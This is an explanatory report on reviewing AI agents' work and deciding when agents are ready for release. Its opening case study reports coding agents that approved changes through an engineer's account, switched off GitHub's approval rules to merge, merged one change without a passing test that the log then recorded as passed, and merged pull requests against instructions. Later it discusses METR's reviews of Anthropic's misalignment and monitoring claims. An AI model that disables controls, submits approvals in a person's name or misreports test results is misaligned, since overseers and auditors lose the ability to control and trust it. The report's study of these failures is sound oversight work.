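The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. At least 83% of them showed signs of agent involvement or came from Manji's account, where agents opened nearly all pull requests. Manji searched about 2,240 saved session files for the commands that had submitted each approval and merge in GitHub's records. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

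From 3 October, GitHub enforced the control without interruption. Over the next two weeks, 263 changes entered the main codebase, excluding routine updates by a bot. Each had a valid approval from another account and a passing test.

| Whose approval the merge relied on | Who opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
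| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with signs of an agent | 57 |
| Manji's account only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's account, with no such signs | 14 |

For the last 71 merges (27%), the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji, the technical lead. In 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change, so the record showed one person reviewing another's work when possibly only one person, or none, had read the code.

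Manji decided to accept some of the 71 changes and told an agent to pass on the approval. For others, Manji left the decision to an agent with instructions to look for faults. Nobody recorded which were which, so it is impossible to say how many had no human decision behind them. The study also doesn't compare faults in the 71 changes with faults in the rest, so it shows that evidence of review was missing, but not necessarily that review failed.

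An audit sample of any size would have missed the problem. If an auditor drew 25 of the 263 merges at random, about seven would probably be among the 71, and all seven would pass because nothing in the record distinguishes them from the other merges. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look.

The other 192 merges do not prove careful human review either. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided. That engineer usually read much of each change but not every line. Manji had no session files from the engineers' computers, so agents may also have submitted some of the engineers' approvals.

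Both engineers thought their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. One ran an agent-written test five times and it failed three times, although the automated checks had passed. Reviews that only reread the code added little. Many of the repeat approvals that GitHub required when a change was altered after approval also added little, and the engineer who ran the test described them as "close to zero effort" when the content hadn't changed.

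GitHub also can't record a conditional approval. The engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as full approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. A reviewer who wants a fix before merging should therefore request changes and approve only after the author makes them.

### When agents control the gate

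In the weeks before 3 October, agents had also used Manji's account to switch the control off. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, scripts repeatedly lifted enforcement for single merges, under an emergency procedure the company had recorded. Of the 59 merges between 28 September and 2 October, 18 had no valid approval beforehand, and four of those were never approved.

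A script also merged four changes on 1 October without a passing test. It had checked a general status instead of the result of the required test, and the company's change log then recorded all four as having passed. An auditor who relied on that log would have wrongly concluded that the changes had passed the required test.

Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. In August, an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. Manji later wrote 45 standing corrections for agents to follow, but technical mechanisms fully enforced only three of them.

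Even with enforcement on, the control covered only the main codebase and production. On 14 October, an agent combined a chain of eight pull requests by merging seven of them into working branches in 58 seconds. In six cases, the approval no longer matched the version merged, and the tests started only 8 to 11 minutes later. The merges broke no rule, and the combined change still needed a fresh approval and a passing test before it entered the main codebase. But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to Manji.

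The study covers one small company over twelve weeks, and its author directed the agents, manages the engineers and chose which incidents to record. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how common the problem is elsewhere, but any company that lets agents use employees' accounts will have the same gap in its records.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people change the protection rules. On GitHub, separate accounts are not enough, because an account that can open a pull request can also review one. The company must also configure the gate to count only approvals from named people, and keep those people's credentials away from the agents. An agent's note that a person approved the change has little value, since the agent could write it whether or not anyone had.

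Bashi AI had not made these changes three days after the study period ended, and agents were still using Manji's account. Manji plans to make the changes before the auditor tests the controls, and to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the company's description of its system.

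## How an organisation decides that a system is ready

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own process, but someone in the company still has to decide whether an agent is good enough to release outputs without review. That person has test results, a list of safeguards and some remaining doubts, and needs a way to weigh them together.

### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of driverless cars call theirs safety cases. Suppose an online shop wants an agent to pay small refunds without human approval. A short version of its case might look like this:

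| Part | For the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent may pay refunds under $50 to existing customers without approval, and wrong refunds will cost less than $1,000 a month |
| Argument | Wrong refunds are rare, and spending limits contain the loss if they become common |
| Evidence | Results from shadow mode, tests of the spending limits, monthly audits |
| Known gaps | Nobody has tested the agent against organised fraud or on products launched since the trial |

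A benchmark score can be part of the evidence, but it doesn't include the intended use or the acceptable loss. Chatrath and colleagues' method comes closer because it produces a "deployment profile" of a qualified policy's reliability, review burden and cost, along with the assumptions behind them.

A checklist has a different weakness, because a team can truthfully tick "monitoring is live" when the monitor only counts failed payments. That monitor would miss a refund to the wrong person, since the payment succeeds. Someone writing the argument has to explain which measurement would reveal a wrong refund, and would probably notice that none does.

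### Can a good average hide a bad agent?

Some methods reduce readiness to a single number. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes the ProofAgent Index, which scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four axes. Evaluation (E) measures its behaviour in adversarial tests. Context (Q) covers the quality of its instructions, reference material and tool descriptions. Compliance (C) is about evidence that it meets laws and internal rules, and governance (G) is about whether the organisation has an owner, monitoring and a rollback plan for it. With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean of the four:

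(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4).

In the paper's tests, an agent needs a score of at least 65 to be "ready with caveats" and at least 85 to be "ready". Some defects, such as a prohibited use or a breach of tool permissions, trigger a hard block, which caps the score at 64. Missing evidence on a required axis also prevents release.

A geometric mean penalises a weak axis more than an ordinary average does. An agent that scores 10 for behaviour and 100 on the other three axes has an ordinary average of 77.5 but a geometric mean of only 56. High scores on the other axes can still make up for bad behaviour, unless a hard block stops the agent. If it scores 100 on those three, it needs only 18 for behaviour to reach "ready with caveats" and 53 to reach "ready".

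In Bousetouane's own validation, a healthcare agent and a finance agent both scored 80 on the index, but only the finance agent passed. The validation covered 12 configurations, which combined two fields (healthcare and finance), three language models, and either a weak or a full set of instructions, guardrails and governance. Each configuration's index came from 25 test turns, and ten other turns determined whether it passed. The healthcare agent used the weakest model and triggered no hard block. It scored 92 for context, 92 for compliance and 93 for governance, but 52 for behaviour, where the finance agent scored 96.

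In a larger test of 10,000 turns, agents running on the weakest model made errors in 52% of turns even with the full setup. Bousetouane suggests requiring a minimum level of capability for release in high-risk uses. Insufficient capability is already one of the hard blocks, so the minimum was apparently too low or missing. Requiring a minimum score on every axis would be a simple fix.

In Bousetouane's published scores, the behaviour score alone perfectly separates the four configurations that passed, which scored at least 96, from the eight that failed, which scored at most about 52. That makes it slightly better than the full index, which has a reported AUROC of 0.98. Yet Bousetouane reports an AUROC of only 0.80 for the behaviour score, which would mean that the other axes add a lot. Bousetouane also attributes a rise in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.98 to the hard-block cap, but the cap changed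 nothing because every blocked configuration had already scored below 57.

The validation also didn't test whether the index predicts real failures. The score and the pass-or-fail result both came from traps set by the same software, which Bousetouane's company develops, and nobody tracked the agents in production. Ten turns are very few, since even a perfect run rules out only failure rates above about 26%. The traps couldn't have shown the value of governance either, because an owner and a rollback plan matter mostly after something has gone wrong.

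For the two stronger models, the full set of instructions, guardrails and governance cut errors from about 49% of turns to less than 1%. The test changed all of these together, so it doesn't show which one helped. Still, a team with a poorly instructed agent should probably fix the instructions before paying for a better model.

### A written authorisation with owners

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a document called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile instead of a score. An organisation uses each profile to authorise one agent for one workflow. The seven sections cover the agent's purpose, working environment, authority, technical controls, evidence, monitoring and change history, and sign-offs. For each action with serious consequences, the organisation records whether the action is reversible, what check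 applies and who approves it.

The profile's main strength is that it assigns responsibility. A named deployment owner answers for the agent's results, and a named risk owner approves its initial authority and every later expansion. The profile also sensibly limits an agent acting on another's request to the permissions that both hold. Under this rule, the Anthropic agent that had no deployment rights could not have got another agent to deploy its fix, provided the system recognised a chat message as a request.

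The World Economic Forum gives no numerical thresholds and no evidence that organisations using the profile have fewer failures. A company must show that its agent "meets the deployment thresholds", but it sets those thresholds itself and could set them low. The process goes from sandbox tests to live operation with limited permissions. It includes no period in which the agent handles real cases while people still make the decisions, even though the World Economic Forum acknowledges that a sandbox can't fully reproduce real conditions.

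### How Waymo approves a driverless release

Waymo has to decide whether each new version of its driving software may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the twelve criteria it uses. Several measure how the car drives, including predicted collisions per million miles compared with human drivers, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car stops where it blocks traffic. Others concern whether the safety work is complete, for example whether engineers have analysed the known hazards and dealt with serious bugs.

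Waymo doesn't combine the twelve results into one number. Favarò and colleagues consider a fully numerical total impossible at present, because the risks come from such different sources. Instead, people judge the results together:

1. Each criterion has an owner, who runs the tests and reports on the new version.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders considers all the reports and drafts a recommendation.
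3. A Safety Board makes the decision and is accountable for it.

The paper gives these people's roles but not their names. The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them once the results are in. No criterion automatically outranks the others. Missing a single target seldom decides whether a system is ready, but single events have blocked releases.

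The board decides both whether and how to release a version. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the miles among cities and spread the rollout over time. An organisation can limit an agent in the same way, by type of request, number of cases a day and group of customers. Such limits give decision-makers an alternative to rejecting a system that is good at most of its work.

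A group can also persuade itself to ignore a fatal weakness, particularly under commercial pressure. Waymo's process makes this harder because the person who measured a bad result presents it and answers questions. A separate team, led by safety experts who don't run the tests, writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

But all of these people work for Waymo, and the paper publishes none of the numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the process is. Favarò and colleagues warn that the criteria are not enough without the engineering and management practices behind them. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that its industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready.

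### Moving up and moving back

Organisations that remove review carefully tend to do it in a similar order, and Vercel's three phases are one version of it.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent proposes an answer, and people decide without seeing it | The agent meets a target set beforehand, on cases not used in its design |
| Human approval | A person approves each output before release | Reviewers catch planted faults, and the limits and rollback work in the live system |
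| Automatic release of the safest tier | Low-risk outputs skip review, and people approve the rest | Audits stay within the limit for a set period, with no serious incident |
| Wider release with audits | More kinds of output skip review, and people check samples | Each new kind of output passes its own test |

Shadow mode comes first because it gives the cleanest comparison: people decide without seeing the agent's answer, so it can't sway them. But the agent's decisions don't take effect in shadow mode, so the organisation learns little about how the payment system handles them or how customers react. Human approval lets the organisation test both while a person can still stop a mistake.

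An organisation doesn't have to reach the last stage. In their review of scheduling software, Liu and colleagues treat systems controlled by a conventional program as alternatives to model-led ones, not as less mature versions. A clinic could similarly keep human approval for blood thinners permanently.

The organisation should also set the conditions for moving back in advance, and how far it moves back depends on the problem. If the monitoring or the rollback breaks, automatic release should pause until someone repairs it. When a new product is introduced, only requests about that product should go to people. After a serious incident, or an audit result above the limit, the whole affected tier should return to human approval until the organisation understands the cause.

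A system should return to shadow mode after a model update, because the existing evidence comes from the old model. The World Economic Forum is less strict. It treats a model swap as a controlled change, and someone assesses whether the swap needs new evidence and a new approval. Chatrath and colleagues require requalification after any material change, which is safer because it is hard to tell in advance which updates matter.

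The organisation can keep the old version in service while the new one runs in shadow mode. Replaying saved cases speeds up the test where the agent makes a single decision, but a saved conversation can't show how a customer would have answered the new model's questions. If the vendor withdraws the old model before the new one qualifies, people have to do the work in the meantime. Handling 10,000 refunds a month at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, or about two full-time employees, and the shop has to be able to find them at short notice.

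### A refund agent, worked through

Suppose the shop's agent runs in shadow mode until it has proposed 2,995 refunds under $50, and staff judge none of them wrong. By the zero-failure rule, the shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the agent's refunds are wrong. At 10,000 refunds a month, that is at most about ten wrong refunds, or $500 in losses.

If an employee costs $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each refund, review costs $1 per refund, or $10,000 a month. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong refunds would save at most $300 of the $500. By the p × d × L rule, review would pay for itself only if more than 3.3% of refunds were wrong. Dropping review would therefore save money even if the true error rate were 30 times the estimated 0.1%.

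The margin may be smaller than it looks, because the $500 is an average. With an error rate of exactly 0.1%, about one month in 20 would bring 16 or more wrong refunds. The $500 also assumes that all 2,995 cases were refunds the agent had decided to pay. If they were requests, and the agent would have refused 40% of them, the evidence covers only 1,797 refunds and the limit rises to about $830 a month. The figure also excludes refunds that the agent wrongly refuses, so the shop needs a separate limit for those.

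**Fraud.** The staff who judged the refunds may have believed some false stories themselves. If they recognise only half of the wrong refunds, the limit doubles to $1,000. A larger problem is that nobody had a reason to attack the agent in shadow mode, and people will behave differently once it controls real money. If a group finds a story that the agent always accepts and uses it 1,000 times at $49, the shop loses $49,000. A trial with honest customers would not have revealed this, however many took part. Someone with a $400 claim that deserves scrutiny could also split it into nine smaller ones. The payment system should therefore enforce the $50 limit on the total for each order and customer.

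Inputs may change after the trial. At 10,000 refunds a month, the shop could collect its 2,995 cases in nine days, which might not include a holiday season, a sale or a new product. Suppose the shop then launches a subscription that accounts for 5% of refunds, and the agent gets 20% of those wrong. That adds 100 wrong refunds a month, or up to $5,000 in losses. The shop can avoid most of this loss by sending staff the refunds for any product that was not in the trial.

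A trial provides less evidence when its errors are correlated. Suppose the shop sells thousands of products with different refund terms, but the trial covered only 50 of them, with about 60 cases each. If the agent gets a product's terms either right every time or wrong every time, the trial amounts to 50 independent tests and rules out only error rates above about 5.8%. A 5.8% error rate would mean 580 wrong refunds a month, at a cost of $29,000, and review would be worth its cost. Running more cases on the same 50 products wouldn't settle whether the shop needs review. It has to test more products or limit automatic refunds to the ones it has tested.

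Many errors can also happen at once. The shop pays about 333 refunds a day, so if a change to its policy page leads the agent to misread every request, the shop could lose up to $16,700 before the next morning. A $12,000 daily limit on total refunds would cap the day's loss at that amount, whatever the cause, and engineers can test the limit directly. If the average refund is $30, normal refunds come to about $10,000 a day, so the limit would rarely interfere with them.

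Because a fault could last for many days, the shop also needs audits. Suppose staff check 500 random refunds a month, about 17 a day, and the shop returns to human approval if they find three wrong ones. A fault that spoils every refund would show up on the first day. At the accepted error rate of 0.1%, the audit would raise an unnecessary alarm in fewer than two months out of 100. If the rate rose tenfold to 1%, the audit would catch the rise in about 88% of months. If the rate tripled to 0.3%, the audit would catch it in only 19% of months, but the extra errors would cost the shop only about $1,000 a month.

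With these limits and audits, the shop could reasonably release refunds for existing customers and tested products without review. Its assurance case should give both figures: about $500 a month if future requests resemble the trial, and up to $12,000 a day if they don't.

### Whether an outsider is convinced

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system released, so it helps to see what happens when an outsider examines one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in one section that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, which is known as misalignment. The section makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent harm from known kinds of misalignment. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise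 tests more often than Anthropic believes.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" in February 2026 but raised the rating to "low" in August because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

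METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

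METR therefore accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument. This matters because limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as models improve, and the case would then depend on the parts METR found weakest. Similarly, if the case for the refund agent rests mainly on the $50 limit, the shop can't use that case to justify refunds of $5,000.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. For its March review of a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had more information, including answers to more than two dozen questions and an internal review that tested the report's arguments.

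Outside review can improve an assurance case as well as assess it. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that they had not. SiliconANGLE describes the threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI sped it up. Nobody can measure that directly, so the threshold is much harder to apply than a limit of three wrong refunds in 500. Setting it in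 advance did not prevent a disagreement about whether the models had crossed it.

Readers outside both organisations can't settle the disagreement because they haven't seen most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to protect information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that evidence had been redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.
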